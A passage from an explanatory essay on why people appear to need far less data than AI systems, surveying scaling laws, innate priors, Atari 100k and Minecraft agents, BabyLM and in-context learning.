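People could acquire such knowledge in childhood or be born with it. Dubey and colleagues point out that the priors that mattered most in their game are also the ones that appear earliest in infants. At two months, babies expect an object to move as a connected whole. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. Two months is little time to learn about objects, which suggests some innate help. But a two-month-old has already been awake for several hundred hours, so the timing doesn't prove it.

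Some defenders of machine learning call evolution our pretraining and argue that a fair comparison would count billions of years of natural selection on the human side. Patel objects that the genome is far too small to store the results of such training. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes.

The genome is smaller than Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record. The total is 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. Patel's figure would be right if each letter took up a byte. The correction helps his argument. He estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill 10 terabytes, over 13,000 times the size of the genome. He also puts the number of synapses (the connections between brain cells)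 at 100 trillion, which is about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't list the strength of each connection.

Evolution could still have supplied a lot without such a list. A short instruction can wire billions of cells if it applies to every cell of a given type. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training begins, and good loss functions, which define what counts as an error. A little information can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If someone has sorted 2^1000 rules into equal groups of 2^10, 990 bits are enough to identify the group containing the right one. That is 124 bytes, about as much as a short sentence, and by the formula for sample size it reduces the examples needed by a factor of 70. EMPA's assumptions are also compact, and on many games they helped it learn from a thousandth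 or less of the network's experience.

The size of the genome therefore rules out only the version of the evolutionary explanation in which people inherit something like the contents of a trained network. People could still inherit a tendency to see the world as objects, causes and agents with goals. Genome size is also irrelevant to Patel's complaint that even pretrained models need too much data for each new skill.

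### Learning rules and innate rewards

The genome might also encode a better learning rule than the one machines use. Nobody knows how the brain adjusts its connections, but Knoche says it is almost certainly not by backpropagation. Backpropagation needs error signals that travel backwards through a mirror image of the forward connections, separate phases for acting and correcting, and simultaneous updates in many layers. Nothing obvious in the brain corresponds to these. Researchers have designed alternatives that a brain could run and that work with noisy, local signals, but on current evidence they don't match backpropagation on large networks. Adam, a standard method for setting the size of each update, has been widely used for over a decade despite many attempts to beat it, although a newer method called Muon has brought real improvements.

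Knoche concludes that the learning rule is unlikely to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. This is reasonable for the rules researchers have tried, but weaker for the brain's own rule, which may not be among them.

Innate rewards may also help explain why people need less data. People are born with drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people, which influence what they pay attention to and practise. Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were evolution's more important discovery. The best evidence concerns curiosity. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long game may never reach it by trying random moves, but a bonus for seeing something new encourages it to explore. Knoche cites Agent57, a program with such bonuses that beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of an Atari test set, including Montezuma's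 Revenge, where rewards are rare. This is evidence that curiosity makes high scores possible, but it is little help in estimating how much practice curiosity saves.

In the small game from Dubey and colleagues' experiment, an agent with a curiosity bonus finished in 4 million actions, while a standard agent without one had not come close after 10 million steps. As a rough estimate, the bonus reduced the number of actions needed by a factor of at least 2.5, and perhaps much more. The agent with the bonus still needed over a thousand times as many actions as a person.

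Curiosity is simple enough for engineers to write down. Knoche expects other drives to be harder to copy, because evolution tuned them over hundreds of millions of years, with each lifetime as a single trial. Knoche reports that even Byrnes, who has written a good deal about reward design, doubts that rewards explain much of the gap. According to Knoche, Byrnes thinks the brain learns with a world model in a way that no one has discovered yet.

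Good teaching looks like a less promising explanation. Knoche observes that children learn most of what they know without anything like a curriculum, that adults become fluent in a language faster through immersion than in a classroom, and that entrants in the BabyLM competition gained little from putting the training text in a helpful order.

### Brain size and the scaling law

Larger networks learn more from the same amount of data. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain, with 100 trillion synapses, is about twenty times the size of a frontier model, which Patel estimates has 5 trillion parameters. Knoche uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured size for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, and gets a ratio of about 15. Larger versions of present models might therefore learn as efficiently as people.

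The best-known way to test this is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a language model that Hoffmann and colleagues presented in 2022. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that would remain in any case, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for having too little data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

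Patel uses the law to ask how much data a model could save if it had unlimited parameters. He starts from a compute-optimal model, one that reaches the lowest loss possible for its training budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can add 1% to N and take 1% off D at no extra cost. This lowers the size penalty by α per cent and raises the data penalty by β per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel out, because otherwise a shift one way or the other would lower the loss:

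$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. With unlimited parameters the size penalty disappears, and the model can get by on a smaller amount of data D′ until the data penalty has grown to fill the space:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1+\frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

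The factor doesn't depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for compute-optimal models of every size. Patel rounds it to ten.

The original constants contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the models from the positions and colours of points in a published graph, and found that the original curve-fitting had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, make the saving about 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and confirmed the law's advice on how to split a budget.

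The form of the equation is more doubtful than its constants. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) showed that the equation's errors grow when a model has very many or very few parameters for its data. They fitted the loss better by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k. This changes the fitted exponents, but not the condition for the best split or the formula for the saving that follows from it. On their two collections of training runs, the saving is between 2.6 and 8.6 with the new law, and between about 4 and 14 with the old one. A saving of 1,000 would require a β of about 0.1 if α and β were equal, and none of these fits has a β below 0.24. Patel is right that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result.

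The brain is finite, and by the same law a compute-optimal model with twenty times as many parameters would need only about 4 to 4.5 times less data. Treating a synapse as one parameter is a guess. Cotra told Filan that her central estimate was one to ten calculations per synapse each time it fires, about once a second, with a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty. But the limit for unlimited parameters applies however many parameters a synapse is worth.

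Patel's choice of a compute-optimal model affects the size of the saving. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that developers train some models on far more data than is optimal for their size, because a small model costs less to run. The extra data has already reduced such a model's data penalty, so most of its remaining loss comes from its size, and extra parameters would help it more than they would help a compute-optimal model. For a model trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens, the law gives a saving factor of about 29. At a hundred times the optimum, the factor is about 140 with the original exponents and 180 with the corrected ones.

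### Whether people are on a different curve

Patel estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than machine learning does. Size can account for only about a factor of ten, so he infers that people are on a different scaling curve.

The Chinchilla law can't show this directly, because it describes one type of network under conditions far from the brain's. An adult who has taken in 200 million tokens has about 0.000002 tokens per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the equation fitted worst for the models with the least data per parameter, and even the five worst of those had up to 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these models had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar computing power. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add that with a fixed amount of data a network gets worse beyond a certain size, because it memorises its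 examples. On a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. A language model as large as the brain would therefore probably do worse on a childhood's worth of words than the law predicts, which weakens the size explanation and supports Patel.

The law also measures the wrong skill for comparing models with people. It gives the amount of data a model needs to predict the next token with a certain accuracy, and according to Knoche, language models were already better than people at this in 2022. People are good at other things, such as following an argument or holding a conversation, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that loss can be an imperfect guide to performance even on language tasks. Nobody can use the law to calculate how much text a network would need to converse as well as an eighteen-year-old.

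Even if people are on a different curve, it might not differ by much. A learner with the same exponents as a language model could reach the same data penalty with 1,000 times less data if its B were only about 7 times smaller with the original exponent, or 13 times with the corrected one. Bryant and Liu point out that the constants in such laws depend on the type of network, the data and the training method. A better prior could reduce B, but so could better data or a new algorithm. Patel's calculation is strong evidence that adding parameters won't close the gap, but it doesn't show whether closing it would take a breakthrough.

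### Small networks in cars

Model size may explain more in driving than in language. Knoche points out that the network that steers a car has to run on a computer inside the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, while a typical machine for running a frontier language model has about 1,100. Sixteen gigabytes can hold about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, if it stores nothing else, and the brain has more than 3,000 times as many synapses. Knoche thinks this limit on size is probably a dominant reason why self-driving systems seem to need so much data. He suspects that more miles of driving can't entirely make up for it, so cars may need better computers.

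A weakness in this explanation is that only the network in the car has to be small. A company can train a much larger one in a data centre, use it to produce examples, and train the small network on those. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving networks partly in simulated worlds that large models generate. The limit on memory in the car may therefore explain why the small network needs so many examples, but not why so many of them have to come from real roads.

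### How much of the gap each explanation could cover

In simple video games, prior knowledge could cover nearly the whole gap, provided the learner also uses it to explore and plan. EMPA narrowed the gap by a factor of a thousand or more on half of its 90 games. This is the strongest result for any of the explanations, although the games were two-dimensional and suited the program's assumptions. Multiplying curiosity's factor of at least 2.5 by EMPA's thousand would count curiosity twice, because EMPA's success already depended on a form of it. Evolution isn't a separate factor either, since it would work by supplying the priors and rewards.

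Waymo's cars have driven on real roads for about 70 times as many hours as a teenager has been awake. A small network could explain this gap if driving followed the same scaling law as language and the network had trained on about a hundred times the optimal data for its size, but both conditions are guesses.

The largest unexplained gap is in language. The large open models train on about 75,000 to 200,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by eighteen. Unlimited parameters would reduce that ratio to between 9,000 and 24,000 for compute-optimal models, or to between 2,600 and 7,000 for models trained on ten times the optimal data. Part of the remaining gap exists because the models learn far more than any one person does. Another part may come from what children inherit and what they learn about the world without words. No experiment has yet measured how much each contributes, so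 a better learning algorithm could account for most of the remaining gap or very little of it.

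## Can machines learn from as little experience as a person gets?

In the comparisons so far, nobody limited the machine's data, and its builders often had little reason to use less. Other researchers give a machine about as much experience as a person would have, then measure what it can do.

### Two hours of Atari

For games, the standard test of this kind is Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games. Each decision lasts four frames, so this comes to 1.85 hours of play, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). The score in each game is

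$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

so random play scores 0 and the human player scores 1.

The human scores come from the professional player in the original DQN experiments, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes. That player had about two hours of practice, so a "superhuman" score here only means beating someone with that much practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an agent called LBC averages more than 100 times the human baseline on Atari, but its median score is only 65% when measured against human world records. The choice of games also helps the machines. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) say the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory.

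EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human player on average within the limit. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that it had a mean score of 1.904 and a median of 1.160, and that it beat the human player in 14 of the 26 games. The DQN, with 500 times as much data, had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959 on the same games. The amount of play needed to reach roughly this standard had therefore fallen about 500-fold in six years.

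*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved the method. Its agent starts with random parameters, as the DQN did, but it learns a world model as well as a way of playing. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called a latent state. A second predicts the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state and an action. A third suggests actions, and a fourth estimates a state's value, which is the total reward expected from that state onward.

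The agent corrects its world model by checking its predictions against the game. After each move, it compares the predicted reward with the real one. It also compresses the actual next screen and trains the second network to predict that compressed state, up to five steps ahead. Earlier related programs learned their world models only from single numbers such as rewards. Each compressed state has hundreds of numbers to check a prediction against, so the agent learns much more from every frame.

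The agent searches within its model before each move. In Atari it considers up to eight actions and runs 16 simulations, each of which extends an imagined line of play by one step. It divides some of the simulations among these actions, drops the weaker half, divides more simulations among the rest, and repeats this until one action is left. The network that suggests actions then trains on the result of the search, so later searches start from better suggestions.

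Old experience is a problem for an agent that improves quickly. A recording from the first ten minutes shows how well a bad player did, which says little about how good the position would be for the present player. EfficientZero V2 therefore returns to stored positions and searches again from each, using its latest networks. It estimates the value of a position s₀ as

$$\hat V(s_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H_n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t + \gamma^{H_n}\,\hat V(\hat s_{H_n})\right)$$

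where N is the number of simulations and simulation n looks H_n steps ahead. The inner sum adds up the predicted rewards r̂ along the way, and the last term is the estimated value of the imagined position where the simulation stops. The factor γ, here 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less. An inaccurate world model would corrupt this estimate, so the agent relies on the rewards it actually received during early training, and always for its most recent experience.

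Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286. (Recalculating from their scores for the individual games gives about 2.7 and 1.2.) A few games inflate the mean. The agent scores almost 14 in Breakout and over 12 in Demon Attack, which together supply more than a third of the total. It beats the human player in 15 games and loses in these 11:

| Game | Human player | EfficientZero V2 | Best of eight other algorithms |
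|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 1,173 |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 185 | 245 |
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 14,433 | 24,460 |
| Chopper Command | 7,388 | 1,197 | 7,549 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 1,136 | 2,385 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 9,705 | 11,161 |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 1,887 | 6,615 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 2,008 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 882 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 1,233 |

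In nine of these games, no algorithm in the comparison beat the human player. One reason is that rewards can be rare. In Freeway, the player scores only when a chicken gets all the way across a busy road. A person who sees the chicken and the road tries to cross.

Frostbite is still on the list, but the gap has shrunk a lot. The improved DQN in the 2016 comparison needed 231 hours to reach 46% of the gamer's score. A program called BBF has the best score in the table, reaching 55% of the gamer's score in less than two hours. BBF uses a larger network than the DQN, learns from each frame many more times, and is trained to predict its own future latent states. It doesn't use search or a world model for planning. For this level of play, better methods have cut the practice needed by a factor of more than 100. However, the two researchers who tried Frostbite after watching a video passed BBF's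 score within about five minutes.

Progress since 2024 looks slow. In 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of only 0.93 for its new method. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reaches 1.10 with a single model for all the games, whereas most agents learn each game separately.

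In a 2021 discussion of the first EfficientZero with fellow alignment researcher Yudkowsky, Christiano said that learning Atari in two hours was "totally unrelated" to how people learn such games quickly. In his view, most of the agent's work is learning to see, which a person has done long before playing. That is a good reason not to treat the agent as a model of human learning. It also means that the agent achieved more in two hours than its score shows, because it learned to see as well as to play.

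### Minecraft from recordings

Atari games are small, and researchers have since tested world models in Minecraft, where players explore an unlimited landscape and make tools from what they dig up. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make increasingly better pickaxes and then find the diamond underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

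DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a specially designed series of lessons. It learns a world model from its own play and trains its behaviour on sequences the model generates. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), all the agents trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. If each step is one tick of the game's clock, which runs at 20 ticks a second, that is about 1,400 hours of play.

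Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recordings in which paid players' mouse and keyboard actions accompany the video. It learned in three stages:

1. It learned to predict the video, given the player's actions.
2. It learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
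3. It practised the tasks inside its own predictions, with reinforcement learning.

Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 new worlds, for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. The previous best agent to learn from recordings alone, OpenAI's VPT, had trained on 270,000 hours of video and rarely got further than making sticks. A version built on Google's pretrained model Gemma 3 imitated the players but did not practise in imagination, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of worlds.

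Dreamer 4 learned mostly from video alone. When the researchers withheld the record of mouse and keyboard actions for all but 100 hours, its predictions of an action's effects were nearly as good as with the full record by one measure of image quality and 85% as good by another. This matters for robots because there is far more video than there are recordings of the actions behind it.

But Dreamer 4 is weak evidence that machines can learn from a human amount of experience. It trained on recordings of people who could already play, and watching them all would take more than a year as a full-time job. It still failed to find a diamond 99.3% of the time. In its imagined world, the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, adds that imagined practice is limited by the model's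 accuracy and the range of situations in its data.

*Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that a system modelling the relations between objects does better than DreamerV3 on long Minecraft tasks. DreamerV3 learns by practising in the game itself, so this result doesn't show whether the method would improve on what Dreamer 4 achieved from recordings.

In 2026, the most striking reduction in the practice a machine needs came from a language model. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of various games and control tasks, including battles from StarCraft, and had it write programs to play them. The programs matched or beat standard reinforcement learning after far less practice, and in some tasks Astra wrote an effective program without any trial and error. But people don't learn games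 by reading their source code, and Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of text. The experiment shows that a learner who already has an accurate model of a game, and knows how to reason about it, hardly needs to practise.

### A childhood's worth of words

The BabyLM challenge, which started in 2023, is the equivalent of Atari 100k for language. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the "strict" track, or 10 million in "strict-small". The larger limit is the organisers' round figure for how many words a thirteen-year-old has encountered. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure Building* (2023) explains that this figure is based on an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year.

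The official texts only partly resemble what children hear. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, in which 28 million words are speech to or around children, 25 million come from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Wikipedia in simple English. Most of the rest is adult conversation. Entrants may substitute other texts within the limit.

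Many of the tests use pairs of sentences. In BLiMP, a large grammar test, a model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence (such as "the dogs bark") than to the ungrammatical one ("the dogs barks"), so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover world knowledge and keeping track of objects in a story. For some tests, the model first gets extra training on the task.

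*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning methods in the first round outscored Llama 2 on the challenge's own evaluation. Meta had trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, about 15,000 times the strict limit. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that GPT-BERT won both tracks in 2024, out of 18 strict and 32 strict-small entries. GPT models predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT does both, so it can learn from the same sentence in two ways.

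The 2025 round ranked models separately for language tasks and for resemblance to people. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the strict-small winner on language tasks was a fill-in-the-blank model that changes which words it hides as training goes on. The top two of 18 teams in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) also used fill-in-the-blank models, of the BERT type. The organisers of the main 2026 round still used GPT-BERT as the baseline representing past winners, which suggests that two further years brought no dramatic advance.

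*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) and Gul and colleagues report that none of the models trained on images and text outperformed the organisers' baselines. Pictures ought to have helped if children learn words quickly because they can see what people are talking about. But the official image data consist of captioned pictures, which are a poor substitute for watching someone pour milk while they talk about it.

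Conversation hasn't helped much either. No entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model that learned from dialogue and then from feedback on its replies. Its best version scored 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for the baseline, although it kept track of objects better.

After the 2024 round, the organisers concluded that entries that used more computation tended to score higher, partly because some models went through the same text hundreds of times. Since 2025 they have limited ranked entries to a total of about ten passes over the text, reasoning that children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

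These results undermine one version of the data claim, that a network needs trillions of words to learn English grammar, since 100 million are enough to teach it most of what BLiMP tests. But grammar is a small part of what a thirteen-year-old has learned from language. The baseline model in the dialogue experiment scored near chance on a test of basic world knowledge, and Gul and colleagues say that getting models of this size to learn from examples in their input remains an open problem. Large models have both abilities, so the extra data appears to teach them mostly about the world and how to take on new tasks.

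### One child's view

Recordings from a camera on a child's head are closer than captioned pictures to the experience from which children learn to connect words with things. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of such recordings from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking life. The recordings provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from the parents.

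Their network converted each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when the frame and the utterance had occurred together and less alike when they had not. The training data had no labels showing which word went with which object. In the test, the network was given a word such as "ball" and had to pick the right picture out of four taken from the child's recordings. It was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67%. On photographs of objects against a plain background, which look quite unlike the child's recordings, the network scored only about 35%.

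A simple learning method can pick up the meanings of some common nouns from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of objects or of what speakers intend. The network had a few advantages over the child, since it received written words already separated from the stream of sound and could go over the same scenes repeatedly. The test covered only 22 categories of visible things, and did not include verbs, grammar or the ways a two-year-old uses words.

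Later work used more video. Orhan and Lake, also in 2024, trained networks on 200 hours of video, without any words, from one child. On various visual tasks, the best network averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The BabyView project then collected 493 hours from a number of children. Models improved when trained on more of this data, but they still performed worse than models trained on curated collections, especially in vision. A few hundred hours is only a few weeks of a child's waking life, so no one has yet tested a network on anything close to a whole childhood of sight and sound.

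### Getting more from the same text

Developers of large models have begun to look for ways to train on less text, or at least less new text. The simplest is to repeat the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same data up to four times is almost as good as training on an equal amount of new data, though the benefit of further passes eventually disappears.

Yang and colleagues (2025) have the model write additional training text, a method they call synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They search the training set for pairs of documents on similar subjects and train a model to write the second when given the first. They then use this model to produce new documents from the old ones and add them to the training data. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it misses what documents have in common. To generate a new document from an old one,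 the model has to capture the idea behind the old one and express it differently. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering expected from 20 times as much original text.

Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on data from neural cellular automata, which contain no language. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which a small network computes each cell's next state from its neighbours. They generated many grids, each with its own random rule, and kept those whose behaviour was neither trivial nor chaotic. The model learned to predict how the grids would change before it trained on text, code or mathematics. To predict a grid, it had to infer the hidden rule from the states it had seen so far. Training on about 160 million tokens of this data made the later training 1.4 to 1.6 times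 faster and lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) by up to 6%. Starting with the grids worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

The grids seem to have given the model a prior, in the sense of the previous section, that leads it to look for rules in its input. They also reduced computing time, while the synthetic documents added to it. But the gains from all three methods are small compared with the gap between models and people. Even a method that replaced 95% of the text would leave a large model with thousands of times as many words as a person takes in by eighteen.

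### Does imagined practice count?

In the exchange where he raised the case of blind people, Byrnes also objected to treating systems like Dreamer and EfficientZero as learners that need little experience. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes said that if 100 of those games had been enough to learn the rules and the rest could have taken place "in its head", he would find this interesting, but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He also pointed out that a person replaying a memory or imagining a chess game isn't paying much attention to the outside world, so rehearsal takes up time in which they could have had new experience.

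EfficientZero V2's published settings give a rough idea of how much imagining it does. It makes about one training update for every real decision, and each update uses 256 stored positions. If every one of them gets a new search of 16 imagined steps, the total is

$$100{,}000 \times 256 \times 16 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{8}\ \text{imagined steps}$$

or about 4,000 for each real one. At the game's normal speed they would last some 7,600 hours, which is eight times as long as the DQN's 924 hours of real play. Unless people unconsciously simulate a game thousands of times faster than they play it, they must be learning in some other way. One reader suggested that they might do something like this, which Byrnes did not find plausible.

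The agent's rehearsal looks less excessive, however, when measured in computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports that its agent takes 17 hours on one graphics card to learn from the two hours of Breakout. At the card's top speed of about 35 trillion calculations a second, this is at most 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations. By Cotra's central estimate of one to ten calculations per synapse per second, a brain with 100 trillion synapses performs between 7 × 10¹⁷ and 7 × 10¹⁸ in the same two hours. These figures give no sign that the machine does far more computation per hour of experience than a brain does, though Cotra's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the person's brain had also been learning for years beforehand. The BabyLM organisers made a similar judgement when they decided against a limit on computation, noting that by some estimates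 their entrants are unlikely to exceed what a child's brain performs.

More computation doesn't automatically improve learning. Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's network about five times as large, which took 14 times as much computing, and its score on Atari 100k, averaged over the middle half of the results, fell from 0.84 to 0.72. When they instead used the additional parameters for five separate networks that pool their estimates, the score rose to 0.96 with eight times the original computing. That 14% improvement over the original score is modest for so much extra computing, but it could be worthwhile in a hospital or on a robot, where each hour of real experience is hard to get.

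Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful when data are scarce and computing is plentiful, but he thinks they are irrelevant to comparing machines with people. The number of imagined steps supports him if the data claim is about how machines and people learn. However, the argument starts from the claim that machines need far more data to reach the same skill, and no one has to collect imagined steps. Counting only collected data, that claim is false for more than half of the Atari 100k games and for much of English grammar. It is still true of Frostbite and probably of Minecraft, and no one has come close to producing a model with the general abilities of an eighteen-year-old from the words an eighteen-year-old has heard.

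## Do trained models pick up new skills quickly?

A company pretrains a model on trillions of tokens only once, so in practice the data claim is about how many examples or hours of practice the model then needs to learn each new skill. If it needs thousands of expert demonstrations every time, rather than a few examples, it is still a slow learner.

### Learning to learn

In her 2020 report, Cotra explained that ordinary training is slow because the update rule handles every example the same way, while a person who meets a surprising case can use reasoning to work out which belief has to change. She expected machines to acquire a similar ability through meta-learning.

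Meta-learning takes a lot of compute because the training tasks are long. To find out which of two networks learns a game faster, the trainer has to let both play until the difference shows, and all that play yields one comparison. Cotra called the time this takes the effective horizon length. Natural selection acted on animals over lives of months or years, so she thought human-like learning might need a horizon about that long, although she allowed that it could be much shorter.

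She worked out a modest case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does:

$$C = H \times F \times 1700\,N^{0.8} = 3600 \times 10^{11} \times 1700 \times (3\times10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2\times10^{25}$$

C is the number of calculations in training. H is the horizon, which she set at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. F is the number of calculations per second of play and N the number of parameters, and she chose both to put the model somewhere between a bee and a mouse. The last factor, 1700N^0.8, is her estimate of how many episodes a network of that size must train on. (Her written formula has 10¹¹ in place of N, but her total only comes out with three billion parameters.)

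The result implies about 65 billion hour-long games, or more than seven million years of play. At Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar, the training would cost $200 million. In 2020 she knew of no strong demonstration that a trained network could learn something that takes a person several minutes to learn, such as a new video game. This didn't surprise her, since few people would pay $200 million for a model that plays new games.

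### Learning from the input

In-context learning depends mostly on a part of the network called attention. For each token, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each of which is a list of numbers, and then combines information from the tokens up to that point:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

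The weight w_ij is large when the query at position i matches the key at position j, and d is the length of the lists. Suppose the input gives invented words with their meanings, "blick dog, dax cup", and then ends with "blick". An earlier layer can record at each position which word came before it. The query at the final "blick" then matches the key at "dog", the word that followed the first "blick", and the value from that position makes "dog" a likely next word. Many layers of this kind can also go beyond copying and apply a rule that several examples share.

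Pretraining encourages this ability because the first half of a document usually helps to predict the second. A recipe's list of ingredients narrows down what its instructions could be, and a made-up name on page one is likely to appear again on page two. Next-token prediction is therefore a kind of meta-learning, in which every document is a short learning task. Lee and colleagues' grids were a purer version, since the model could predict them only by working out a new rule each time.

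The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought Cotra had given too little weight to early dates, asked whether GPT-3 might already be as sample-efficient as a person. He estimated that a twenty-year-old has read about 300 million tokens and can remember a new fact after reading it once or twice. GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, and he thought it could do the same. But the person had also had twenty years of sight, so he found it unclear which was more sample-efficient. One reader objected that a fair comparison would then have to include walking and everything else the person had learned. Kokotajlo came to think that people who called GPT-3 inefficient meant that it would need a lot of extra training to learn new skills. Another reader suggested that GPT-3 was inefficient over its whole training but efficient at learning each additional thing.

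It is also possible that examples in the input teach a model very little. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, suggests that they may only help the model recall something it learned in training. If models could pick up a new idea from a few examples, the essay argues, they should be able to solve the puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

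The AI researcher François Chollet introduced those puzzles in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Leaving out some weighting terms, his measure is an average over many tasks of

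$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has met before. Two systems that reach the same skill are equally intelligent by this measure only if they started with equal knowledge and had equal practice.

A test based on this definition has to hold priors and experience constant. Chollet limited the knowledge his puzzles require to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can move or collide. He controlled experience by making every puzzle different and giving only a few examples of each. Experience is much harder to control with pretrained models. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles has far more relevant experience than a person who has never seen one, even if both get the same three examples in the test.

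### Grid puzzles

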